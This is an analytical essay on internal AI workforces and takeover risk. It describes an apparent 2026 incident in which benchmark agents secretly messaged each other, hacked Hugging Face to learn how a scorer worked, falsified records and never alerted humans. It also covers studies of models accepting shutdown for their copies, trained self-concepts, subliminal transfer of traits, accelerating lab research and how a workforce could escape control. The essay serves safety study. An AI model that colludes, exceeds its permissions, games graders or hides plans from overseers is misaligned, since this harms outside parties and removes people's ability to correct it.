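The obvious objection to Drexler's account is that laboratories now run general agents, such as those OpenAI uses at most stages of its research. Training one versatile model and copying it is cheaper than building a specialist for every task, and having one copy handle a long task from start to finish avoids repeatedly passing context between systems. Developers also train for qualities that Drexler's services wouldn't need. OpenAI, quoted in CyberScoop, said it trained one internal research model to advance "persistence and multiagent collaboration".

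Drexler could answer that a model can do many kinds of tasks without having a broad goal. If a company gives each copy one task and a fixed budget, and isolates it from the others, that copy is close to a bounded service, however versatile the model is. In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents under roughly those conditions.

### The Hugging Face incident

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each had to use a known weakness in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden code. OpenAI meant them to work in isolation, but many found a way to leave messages for each other, and some broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

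Two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying what had happened. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 took part in the attack. At its height, over 90% of the agents active on the message board joined in.

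The board began when one agent concluded that its task was impossible and asked the others for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages. They soon worked out how to produce the hidden code for any of the tasks, but they believed that an automated scorer would read the records of their work and reject a code they had found in the wrong way. Hundreds of agents then looked for ways to fool the scorer. They attacked Hugging Face mainly because they hoped to learn how the scorer worked.

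In fact, OpenAI wasn't using a scorer that read those records, so the agents could have submitted the codes within hours and received full marks. Twelve hundred capable agents spent days on a problem that didn't exist, partly because they had all read the same paper about the test and drawn the same wrong conclusion.

The agents were nonetheless well organised. One with a large budget took over from another that had the same task but less time left, read its notes, and referred to it as "my predecessor". It then sent hundreds of assignments. When Wijk and colleagues traced the work of 30 randomly chosen agents, they found that nine had received assignments from it, either directly or through others. Agents set up personal mailboxes, let each other veto risky actions, and began signing messages after one accidentally posted under another's name. The investigators believe the group achieved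 things that even a long-running agent of similar ability could not have achieved alone.

The agents sometimes failed to coordinate. One gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan, got no reply, and went ahead. Another found that someone had changed its files after it had asked everyone not to. The chief coordinator complained about duplicated effort, as one would expect from agents that think alike.

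The agents' shared dispositions mattered even without shared memory. On 6 July, before the main test, OpenAI replaced the software that earlier agents had used to leave messages, which erased the messages and the plans in them. The new agents started the following evening with the same tendency to make such plans, and within a day some of them had set up their own message board.

Most of the agents had no occasion to act on that tendency. No model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%), but OpenAI reports that these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved. Agents that could work for longer were also more likely to take part. This looks like the intermediate version of the 1% example, in which a widespread tendency appears only in certain circumstances.

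The incident counts against relying on task limits alone. Each agent had one assignment and a finite budget, as Drexler recommended, but these limits didn't keep the agents within their assignments. The incident is weaker evidence against his other recommendations, because the test had little of the variety or restraint that he thought would prevent collusion. The agents came from only two models, had very large budgets, and had training that encouraged them to persist and collaborate.

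### What the agents wanted

The agents may have coordinated on this scale without sharing a lasting aim. The investigators used an AI classifier to identify motives in the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour, allowing several motives per agent. The classifier found that 97 were seeking access to the scorer or information about it, and 89 were seeking solutions or records of earlier attempts. Only 21 mentioned helping their peers, strengthening the group or returning a favour.

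These figures fit the example of students who all want to fool the same marking machine. A method that worked for one agent would probably work for the rest, so agents that cared only about their own tasks had good reason to share what they knew. On this reading, they had similar goals and could coordinate, but they would cooperate only while the same discovery helped them all.

Some agents did more for the others than self-interest seems to require. They ran experiments that could end their own chances of passing and sent the others the results. One left a program that would report on the scorer after the agent had stopped running. It reasoned that this wouldn't help its own task but would be altruistic.

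The agents that made these sacrifices often had little to lose. Many had little budget left or believed that the scorer would reject them anyway, and recruiters looked for agents in that position. One agent that still had a large budget hesitated, then decided, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another promised to run a dangerous experiment, tried to delay it by two hours, and gave in when a fellow agent urged it to keep its promise. The agent that first suggested reporting on the scorer removed its own device shortly before submitting its work, to avoid the risk of failing. Agents devoted to a collective wouldn't need this much persuasion, although agents that cared only about themselves should have refused more often.

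OpenAI's explanation is less dramatic. It trains its models to work together through an official tool, and it thinks this habit spread to channels it had not intended. Its review of one training run found that the rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly steady, while the more serious kind, such as sharing data that agents weren't supposed to share, rose sharply. Agents may also have treated requests from other copies as instructions, following them as they would an employer's.

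A reproduction of the incident gives this explanation some support. In *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026), researchers added a sentence telling agents that they had been trained to collaborate effectively with others when helpful. The agents then contacted each other much more often. The researchers call this crude evidence, since telling a model about its training isn't the same as training it.

The cooperation also extended beyond copies of one model. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of OpenAI's internal research model, and about 5% were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. The two groups worked together despite having different weights, so shared weights were not necessary for cooperation. But they came from the same company and were in the same situation, and they might not have cooperated as readily with another company's model.

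Very few agents acted as a check on the rest. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a proposal to email a real researcher and ask for access to data. But in about 1,300 records of agents' work, the investigators found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and no agent actually alerted one. Some thought that reporting wasn't their job or saw no easy way to do it. Others raised their concerns on the message board, which they treated as the proper authority.

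This weakens the reassuring part of the 1% example, because a loyal majority protects a company only if its members see reporting misconduct as part of their work. In July, agents that had no plan against OpenAI didn't report others that were breaking the rules, and usually joined them.

The agents showed little interest in lasting power or in deceiving people. They put great effort into falsifying records, and about 7% of the transcripts contained some false entries. But the false entries that the investigators found were all small, obvious tests, and the agents' stated purpose was to fool the scorer. However, the investigation covered less than a week of the incident in any depth, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack, and they could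 not rule out that it had misled them.

### Whether models favour their copies

To find out why agents cooperate, researchers have to give them choices in which different motives lead to different actions. An agent that helps a copy because their goals overlap should stop when their interests diverge, while one that values the copy for its own sake should keep helping. Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, argue that the Hugging Face incident doesn't show which motive the agents had, because either could have produced the same behaviour.

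The researchers designed an imaginary world in which AI models earn credits by doing tasks. Each model pays 10 credits per round for its computing and shuts down permanently if its balance falls below zero. The researchers offered models choices that affected both their own balance and another model's. They varied how they described the other model, including as a continuation of the first, a fork of it, or a model with different weights.

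The experiment described another model to GPT-5.6 Sol as either its "continuation" or its "fork". Only the word differed, and in both cases the other model had a complete copy of GPT-5.6 Sol's working memory up to that point. GPT-5.6 Sol valued credits for the other model as highly as its own under either label. But when it could let itself shut down so that the other model received 10,000 extra credits, it usually agreed if that model was called a continuation and almost never if it was called a fork.

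The model was also willing to let its continuation shut down in return for 100 credits for itself. It seems to have counted only their combined credits. That is close to acting as one agent, but it depended on a single word in the instructions. A company that described its copies as colleagues instead of continuations might see quite different behaviour.

Claude Fable 5.1 was more generous and less selective. It valued other models' credits as much as its own, let itself shut down so that others could continue, and gave up tasks it preferred, whether or not the other model shared its weights. The main exception was that Fable was more willing to let a model shut down if that model spent its spare credits on video games. A workforce of such agents might cooperate very well, but we couldn't call this loyalty to copies, because Fable treated models with different weights almost the same way.

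Copies can also have a reason to cooperate even if they don't care about each other. Suppose each of two copies can either keep one credit or give the other copy three. Each copy does better by keeping the credit, whatever the other does. But if the copies are certain to choose alike, either both keep and end up with one credit each, or both give and end up with three each. Philosophers disagree about whether a copy should then treat its own choice as settling the other's.

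To make this reasoning more attractive, Perrault and Wilder told models that their evaluation would run many times and that success meant a high average score for the model. Two of the three models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3, became more selfish. Shared weights make cooperation between copies possible, but only Fable moved in the direction the reasoning predicts, giving more weight to credits earned by its continuation or fork than to those earned by others.

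The experiments involved imaginary credits, and the models could often tell that the situation was artificial. Perrault and Wilder found that changes in wording could greatly change the models' behaviour, and they doubt that current models have settled attitudes towards other agents. They expect later models' attitudes to be more durable, because a developer that wants agents to work as long-term employees has a reason to give them a stable sense of who they are.

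### Teaching a model what "I" means

Another experiment suggests that a small amount of training could do this. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, took five models with publicly available weights and trained versions of each to use "I" for different things. One version used it for the model's weights, another for a single running copy, and others for the model's goal, its preferences or its whole family of models. The training data for each version was 1,200 short questions and answers about identity, from which the researchers had removed anything that expressed a wish or recommended an action.

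Before this training, the models called an identical copy "me" in fewer than 1% of their responses. Afterwards, the figure was 70% for versions that identified with their weights, 80% for those that identified with their goal, and 83% for those that identified with their preferences. It was zero for versions that had learned they were a single running copy.

The training also changed which replacements the models approved. The original models approved being shut down and replaced by an identical copy 47% of the time and by an unrelated model 58% of the time, so they did not favour copies. Versions that identified with their weights would usually give up their own run if the same weights kept running elsewhere. They approved an identical replacement 74% of the time, but an unrelated one only 18% of the time.

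How the copies behaved would depend on their self-concept. Copies that identified with a single run would have little reason to protect each other. Copies that identified with their weights might defend those weights against a company that wanted to retrain them, but they would regard a retrained successor as a different agent. Copies that identified with their goal could cooperate with any system that pursued it, including a successor with new weights or even a rival company's model. This goal-based self-concept is the most worrying for the misalignment cycle, in which each generation passes its aims to the next.

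Hao and Ho report that models that can see other instances as themselves tend to build a successor as their own continuation when they have control over it. They trained models to have a particular self-concept, then observed these choices in written scenarios, so their results are stronger evidence that a developer could create this tendency than that any company has. But developers already teach models what they are during ordinary training, and most have not decided what a model's "I" should refer to.

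### Traits that pass through data

A model might also shape its successor unintentionally. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le, Chua and colleagues (2025) made a model prefer owls and had it write lists of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a plain list, then trained another copy of the original model on what remained. The lists never mentioned owls, but when the researchers asked the second copy for its favourite animal, it chose the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before this training.

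Harmful traits spread in the same way. The researchers trained a model to behave badly, had it write more numbers, and removed any with sinister associations. A copy trained on the remaining numbers gave some alarming answers to ordinary questions, even though the lists would have looked harmless to a person checking them.

The effect mostly disappeared when the two models came from different families. A trained model's output carries slight traces of how its weights have changed, and a copy that started from the same weights can absorb those traces by learning to imitate the output. Cloud and colleagues proved mathematically, for a simplified case, that if both models start from the same weights and the changes are small enough, imitating the altered model's output on any subject moves the copy closer to that model.

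Subliminal learning could spread a disposition through training. If a company updates an existing model with data written by its own copies, a trait might pass through even a careful filter. Training the next model from new random weights should largely prevent this. Because subliminal learning happens during training, it wouldn't let running copies send each other secret messages or agree on a plan.

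## Does automated research give one developer a lasting lead?

Rival developers can keep a dangerous AI workforce in check only if their own models are nearly as capable. A company whose agents sped up its research enough might pull so far ahead that nobody else could inspect its models or defend against them. That depends on how much agents speed up research, and on whether faster research makes a lead last longer or only means that a lead of the same length gives a larger advantage in capability.

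### How research could speed itself up

Better software lets a developer get more AI work out of the same chips. If agents do the research, they can use the extra work to improve the software again. Alan Chan and colleagues discuss where this might lead in *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (September 2026). Pistillo and colleagues use that paper's definition of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI speeds up AI progress so much that years of advances take months or less. In a software intelligence explosion, this happens through better software alone.

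The loop doesn't necessarily accelerate, because researchers tend to find the easy improvements first. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025) compare the two effects using a number called *r*, which is how many times the efficiency of AI software doubles when the total research effort that people and machines have ever put into it doubles. If *r* is above 1, each improvement provides more new research labour than the next one requires, so progress accelerates even with a fixed stock of chips, whereas progress slows if *r* is below 1.

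Suppose that agents do all of a company's research, and that the software's efficiency takes six months to double for the first time.

- If *r* is 0.8, each doubling takes about 19% longer than the one before.
- If *r* is 1, every doubling takes six months.
- If *r* is 1.2, each doubling takes about 11% less time than the one before, and the pace of progress doubles after a little over two years.
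- If *r* is 2, each doubling takes about 29% less time, and the pace doubles after about ten months.

An *r* slightly above 1 is enough for acceleration, but the acceleration could be slow enough for rivals and governments to respond. In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, Davidson and Tom Houlden (2025) used a range for *r* of 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of about 1.2. They guessed that there was a 60% chance of fitting more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and a 20% chance of fitting more than ten years into the same period. Because their range extends well below 1, they could not rule out that the loop would die out.

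### When the chips run short

Agents also need chips to test their ideas. If an AI company had a thousand times as much research labour but the same number of chips, it could end up with a long queue of experiments.

Economists describe this with a formula for how two inputs combine. L is research labour, K is the computing power available for experiments, and both start at 1. The number σ, called the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily one can replace the other. If the two inputs have equal weight, then:

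Research output = (½ × L^ρ + ½ × K^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

Now multiply labour by a thousand and leave the computing power at 1.

- At an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1 and output is 1 ÷ (½ ÷ 1,000 + ½), or about 2. Even infinite labour could not raise output above 2.
- At an elasticity of 1, the formula becomes the square root of L × K, so output rises about 32 times.
- At an elasticity of 2, output rises about 266 times.

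The same thousandfold increase in labour could therefore hardly matter or transform the field, depending on how easily labour can replace computing power, which nobody has measured well. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) tried to estimate this from past data on leading AI developers and got conflicting answers. In one version of their analysis, labour and computing power replace each other easily. In the other, which accounts for realistic experiments needing more computing power each year as the best models grow, they barely replace each other at all.

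The disagreement is partly about how large an experiment must be to be useful. If researchers can learn what they need from small models, clever agents can make a lot of progress with the chips they have. But if many ideas work on small models and fail on large ones, agents have to test them at nearly full size, and the company has enough computing power for only a few such tests. Agents might also ease the shortage by catching faults before an experiment starts, or by finding cheaper ways to train the models they test. The formula treats computing power as fixed at 1, but it doesn't show how much agents will learn from each hour of it.

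### Asking the researchers

Anthropic's staff have reported increasingly large productivity gains from AI. Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* collects the company's internal surveys up to May 2026. In February, the median researcher reported being twice as productive with Claude Opus 4.6. Estimates for the next major model, Claude Mythos Preview, averaged four times. By October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff using the company's most capable internal model estimated that they were about twelve times as productive, double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

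These numbers probably overstate the gain. Todd points out that software engineers in an earlier METR study greatly overestimated how much AI helped them, and that people who answer informal surveys tend to be heavy users. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thought the true gain with Mythos Preview was about 1.6 times instead of four. Since AI progress also depends on computing power, Todd estimated that a gain of that size would make progress only about 1.2 times as fast.

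Controlled studies, which compare how long people take on tasks with and without AI, have the opposite problem. When METR (2026) repeated its study of software developers, it found that the study was systematically missing the tasks on which AI would help most, along with many of the most enthusiastic users. METR attributed this mainly to developers' rising expectations of AI and concluded that its estimate was probably too low. As AI becomes more useful, fewer people will want to work without it for a study.

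In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic used a staff survey to help argue that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but criticized the evidence for it. The survey had few participants and coarse answer options, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that Anthropic had not accounted for how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it. METR accepted the conclusion partly because of its own tests of the model. It noted in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that much of Anthropic's remaining evidence was not public.

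The objection about partial automation turned out to be important, because by the autumn the dispute was over whether research at Anthropic had doubled in speed while people still directed it.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The METR study that found AI mainly assisting Anthropic's researchers also measured how fast the company's models were improving. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff on the study for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews, and saw the scores of unreleased Anthropic models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the results, though Anthropic had the right to remove anything not already public.

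METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores into one number. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Taking all its evidence together, METR judged that the company was improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

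Much of the difference between this result and Anthropic's earlier figures comes from three unreleased models that the company finished training between July and October. According to the blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times when it released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, and about 1.7 times when it released Haiku 5.5. Including the internal models raised the estimate to 1.9 times. Anyone who looked only at the released models could reasonably have concluded that progress was slower.

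METR was confident that Anthropic's speed-up did not come from faster growth in its training compute. It guessed that about 80% of the current speed-up came from AI, but thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. According to the 80,000 Hours podcast transcript *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a wave of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but could not explain why it lasted.

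The result could be too high. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that the index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may exaggerate how much better the models are at other work. Progress may also have been unusually slow in the period METR used for comparison. According to Bot Mutiny, different choices in the analysis give results from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. The 1.4 figure may be lower because the index understated how good Anthropic's older models were, or because Anthropic tunes its models to the tests less than its competitors do.

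The public also has to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR's own team had some disagreements about the findings. Even so, METR's conclusion is much stronger than a staff survey, because METR saw evidence that no outside group had seen before. But it covers only one company, and a doubling of Anthropic's speed would not put it further ahead if its rivals had also doubled theirs.

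### What a doubling implies about the agents

If AI has doubled the overall speed of progress, it must have increased the amount of research labour by considerably more. Cotra (2026) works out how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She is now at METR, but she was giving her own opinion and did not work on METR's assessment or see the removed evidence.

Her calculation starts from the fact that models improve through both better software and more computing power for training. Suppose that in a normal year a company gets the equivalent of two doublings from software and two from computing, or four in total. To get twice as many, eight, while its computing grows at the usual rate, it needs six from software, three times the usual number. If software normally provides two doublings and computing only one, the company needs six in total to double its usual progress.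 Five of those have to come from software, 2.5 times the usual number.

Labour has to rise even more because researchers also need chips for experiments. Cotra assumes that labour and computing matter about equally, with an elasticity of substitution of 1. Output then grows with the square root of labour, so making software improve three times as fast takes nine times the labour. Allowing for uncertainty, she estimates that doubling overall progress would have required four to nine times the labour at the start. The company has since used up some of the easier discoveries, so she thinks it may now take about ten times.

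A tenfold increase in this sense means every researcher does everything ten times faster. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve less, since they would need to coordinate and would duplicate one another's work. Cotra's estimate is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff report, but METR considers those reports very weak evidence, and her figure depends heavily on the elasticity she chose.

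We can run her calculation in reverse to test the bottleneck argument. With equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5, software could never improve more than twice as fast, however much labour was added. Doubling overall progress requires software to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast, so if METR's central estimate is right and AI labour caused most of the speed-up, the bottleneck can't be this severe. But if the true speed-up is 1.3, software needs to improve only about 1.5 or 1.6 times as fast, which a fourfold increase in labour would achieve even at an elasticity of 0.5. The evidence therefore makes a severe bottleneck less likely but doesn't rule it out.

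### The threshold in Anthropic's safety policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company will manage severe risks, has its own definition of dramatic acceleration. Reaching that threshold is supposed to trigger stronger security and monitoring. The threshold is met if a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of progress doubles, so that two years' worth of normal progress happens in one.

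Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that the pace of progress must be double both the pace Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest pace it sustained without that help. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase, and further acceleration must look likely. A lucky burst of progress from a new datacentre would not meet this definition.

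In August, Anthropic reported that progress had accelerated by less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but said they might plausibly have crossed the factor-of-two threshold. METR calculated that figures in the private version of Anthropic's report implied a speed-up of 1.97 times. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by July.

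Anthropic changed its position over the next few months in documents for investors. Before a company can sell shares to the American public, it must file an S-1 registration statement that describes its business and risks. On 2 November, Anthropic amended its S-1 to acknowledge that it had failed to notice a significant acceleration until after it happened, and to warn that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it amended the S-1 again and announced that it had met the threshold.

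Anthropic based the announcement on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, it had published an assessment of its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, which concluded with some uncertainty that the model did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the assessment covers a single model, while the announcement concerns the company's future pace. But outsiders can't check the forecast, because Anthropic did not say how large the expected acceleration would be, when it would happen, or which models would produce it.

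Cotra read METR's results as showing that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold. But Anthropic defines that threshold relative to the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much, and METR's comparison period may have been unusually slow. METR's measurement could therefore be accurate even if Anthropic had not yet crossed the threshold at the time.

A developer still has good reason to act on a forecast, because tests show an acceleration only after researchers have done the work that caused it. A developer that waits until tests clearly show two years of progress in one year could strengthen its security too late. But a developer can skew a forecast up or down to suit its interests, and investors and regulators will be reading it.

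### How soon people might leave the loop

A doubled pace is far from fully automated research, but METR saw signs that autonomous work would soon matter more. It found no bottleneck in ideas, computing or data that would clearly stop progress in the next twelve months. It had little confidence in that finding, though, because its view of these bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more.

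Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation would lead to superintelligence within a year. thezvi quotes a similar calculation by Todd, who extended the trend in Anthropic's figures on how much of its research Claude leads. On that trend, Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year.

The leading companies' own dates are only slightly later. Pistillo and colleagues report that the companies expect to finish handing research over to AI in 2027 or 2028. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The AI Futures Project had moved away from 2027 after publishing its scenario, but said in the title of its November 2026 update that it looked like the intelligence explosion would happen in 2027 "after all".

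These dates are much earlier than those forecast a year before. In August 2025, METR wrote in *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* that if trends continued, agents might take less than a decade to match human researchers on difficult, months-long projects. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Many informed people have recently underestimated how fast AI would progress, which is a reason to take the short timelines seriously.

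A straight line drawn through a few months of data may not hold, because the share of research that Claude leads could rise quickly while agents take over routine work, then more slowly once only the hardest decisions remain. OpenAI's date is a target, and companies often miss targets. Plausible dates for full automation still span a wide range, which now includes next year.

### Two laboratories, half a year apart

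Suppose two companies follow the same path, but one is six months behind. Each improves at a normal pace until its models reach a certain threshold, after which its research runs three times as fast. The table shows each company's position in years of normal progress from that threshold.

| Months after the leader crosses | Leader | Rival | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 1.0 |
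| 6 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Automated research triples the gap in capability, from six months of normal progress to eighteen, which makes the lead more valuable. But the rival still reaches each stage exactly six months after the leader did.

AI models improve a lot with a year and a half of normal progress. 80,000 Hours recalls that in late 2023, Claude was a chatbot that couldn't look at a photo or search the internet. Two years later, Anthropic said Claude could work alone for more than thirty hours to build an office messaging app. A company ahead of its nearest competitor by a year and a half of such progress could probably find weaknesses in the competitor's systems that the competitor could not find itself.

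The gap would grow further if research kept accelerating. At ten times normal speed, six months of research would produce five years of normal progress. A short lead in calendar time might then give one company a decisive strategic advantage, as Bostrom feared.

A fast-growing lead in capability can also shrink again. Suppose the leader uses up the best ideas and slows to a quarter of normal speed, while its rival is still progressing at three times normal speed. If the rival reaches the point where the leader slowed six months after the leader did, the leader is only about six weeks of normal progress ahead. The lead in capability grows when the leader speeds up and shrinks when it slows down, even if the calendar gap stays at six months. To stay ahead for good, the leader has to use its advantage before it slows down, or find a way to lengthen the calendar gap.

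### What could lengthen the lead or shorten it

Having more chips would lengthen a developer's lead, and automating research makes that advantage more important. When people do the research, a company that doubles its chips can run more experiments but has no more researchers. If the elasticity of substitution between researchers and experiments is 1, its research output rises by about 41%. Once agents do the research, the same chips supply both the labour and the experiments, so doubling them could double the output.

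Suppose the leader in our example has enough extra computing power to do research twice as fast as its rival. Work that takes the leader 12 months takes the rival 24. The rival also starts six months late, so it finishes 18 months after the leader, triple the original gap. The leader may be able to sustain this speed advantage because better models bring in more revenue and investment, which can buy more chips. In November, Anthropic was preparing an initial share sale that Scripps News described as possibly the largest ever.

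Secrecy would also help the developer keep its lead. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removal of evidence from METR's assessment partly on commercial grounds. In remarks carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he also warned that publishing the evidence "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". This is a reasonable safety argument, since faster rivals would leave everyone with less time to prepare. But withholding the evidence also protects Anthropic's lead, and outsiders can't tell how much each reason contributed to the decision.

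McCandlish's worry implies that rivals could catch up quickly if they knew what Anthropic had done. Leaks, imitation and theft let a rival skip work the leader had to do. If a well-informed rival needs six months for work that took the leader twelve, it can start six months late and finish at the same time. Just knowing which of a hundred expensive experiments succeeded would let it avoid running the other ninety-nine. Competitors can learn even from METR's public conclusion that automating research seems worthwhile.

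A rival could also catch up by being less careful. Pistillo and colleagues point out that each step towards full automation speeds up research more than the one before. Suppose agents do their share of the work almost instantly, but human decisions still take 10% of the time the whole process used to take. Research can then go at most ten times as fast. If a company cuts the time for those decisions to 5%, the limit rises to twenty times. A follower with slightly worse models might therefore overtake a more cautious leader by asking people for approval half as often.

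### Who is ahead now

Outsiders can't measure the current lead precisely, because each company's best models may be unreleased. At the time of METR's assessment, Anthropic had three internal models that were better than any available to the public, and the model with which OpenAI claimed to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem was also unreleased. Comparing the companies' products therefore wouldn't show which company had the better model for its own work. METR's study can't settle the question either, because METR didn't have matching access to OpenAI or Google. Todd's evidence from May shows at least that a developer can catch up after falling behind. Anthropic had been behind on Epoch's index, and Todd thought that its apparent acceleration with Mythos Preview might simply be the company catching up.

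Anthropic argued in *2028: Two Scenarios for Global AI Leadership*, a May 2026 paper quoted by Pistillo and colleagues, that once the best models help to build their successors, an early advantage could compound "into a durable lead in AI itself". The two-laboratory example supports part of this claim, because the leader's advantage in capability does grow. But that advantage becomes durable only if the leader also has more chips, keeps its methods secret, or uses its temporary advantage to hold others back. Anthropic's own recovery is weak evidence against a durable lead, because people still did most of the research at the time, and people can take what they know to a competitor.

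## How takeover from inside a laboratory differs from takeover by a single superintelligence

Having much better AI than anyone else doesn't by itself give a developer control of a country. In the classic argument, a single superintelligence takes control by outthinking everyone. Each copy in an internal AI workforce might be far less capable than that, but the workforce would start inside a company that already depends on it.

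| | One superintelligence | A workforce inside a laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Where the aim comes from | Its values drift while it rewrites itself | An accident in training, or a person, puts the aim into weights that every copy uses |
| What makes it powerful | One mind better than any human | Many copies doing most of a company's work |
| How it improves | It redesigns itself | The copies train a new model, which may not share their aim |
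| Access | It has to escape from its makers' computers | It already has permission to use the company's systems |
| How people could discover it | They notice a sudden rise in ability, if they notice anything | A copy's records, reasoning or behaviour exposes the plan |
| What defeats it | Very little, once it is ahead | The company cuts off its access, stops the chips or returns to older weights, while it still can |
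| What people do | They get in the way, or fall for its tricks | They keep handing over work, and some may be plotting themselves |

### Minds, numbers and access

A single superintelligence could attempt a takeover without anyone else's agreement, whereas copies of an AI working inside a laboratory would need a common plan to take over deliberately. Copies that each pursue only the success of their own task have no such plan, though they may all have the same fault.

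A takeover also needs many workers if it depends on doing many ordinary jobs at once, such as writing a company's code, reviewing it and running its security, whereas one that depends on an idea no human could have needs a very able mind. The first kind of takeover can lead to a system capable of the second. In *AI 2027*, the workforce of Agent-4 copies builds the far more capable Agent-5, so a takeover that begins with many workers ends with something close to the classic superintelligence.

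A program that edits its own code can improve without anyone's approval, but a workforce improves by training a new model, which ties up a large share of the company's chips and usually requires a person's approval. The copies would also have to give the new model their own aim, which is the same problem their developer failed to solve when training them. They couldn't be sure they had succeeded, and if they had failed, the new model might report them.

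In the classic story of takeover by a single superintelligence, the AI has to get out of its makers' computers, perhaps by hacking or by persuading someone to connect it to the internet. Agents that write a company's code and run its experiments already have passwords and permissions. Escaping might even leave them with less computing power, since few places have as many chips as the datacentre they came from. METR uses the term "rogue deployment" for a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission, which could happen entirely on the developer's own machines.

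Agents working inside a company are also easier to monitor and restrain. A superintelligence that arose in a week might give people one warning or none, whereas thousands of agents leave months of records of what they read, wrote and ran. The developer can revoke their permissions or question copies separately, as OpenBrain does in one ending of *AI 2027*. These measures would be useless against a system that had already surpassed human abilities, and they would stop working against even a much less capable workforce once it controlled the company's security.

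### What the workforce version has to assume

Takeover by an internal AI workforce doesn't require a sudden leap in ability. A company could end up in the same position by handing over its research gradually over three years. This kind of takeover also doesn't require a superintelligence, and researchers disagree about whether losing control of AI does. Some of the definitions reviewed in *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) refer explicitly to superintelligence, while the computer scientist Stuart Russell's requires only a "sufficiently capable machine".

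The workforce version is not necessarily more likely than takeover by a single superintelligence. It replaces two of that scenario's premises with three others: that the copies keep cooperating, that people keep delegating to them, and that no copy reveals the plan.

OpenAI's agents kept cooperating for days in July, mostly because the same discovery would have helped them all. Each copy would benefit much less from a plan to gain power over several years. Most copies would finish their tasks and stop running long before the plan succeeded, so they would have to value an outcome that only later copies would see.

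The premise about delegation has better support. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied methods from industries such as aviation to an imaginary AI company whose agents write its code. They count control as lost when people can no longer reliably check, reverse or halt the agents' changes in time to prevent serious harm. In their analysis, this can happen gradually, without any single dramatic failure. For example, a reviewer may approve each change correctly while nobody examines the combined effect of a thousand approved changes.

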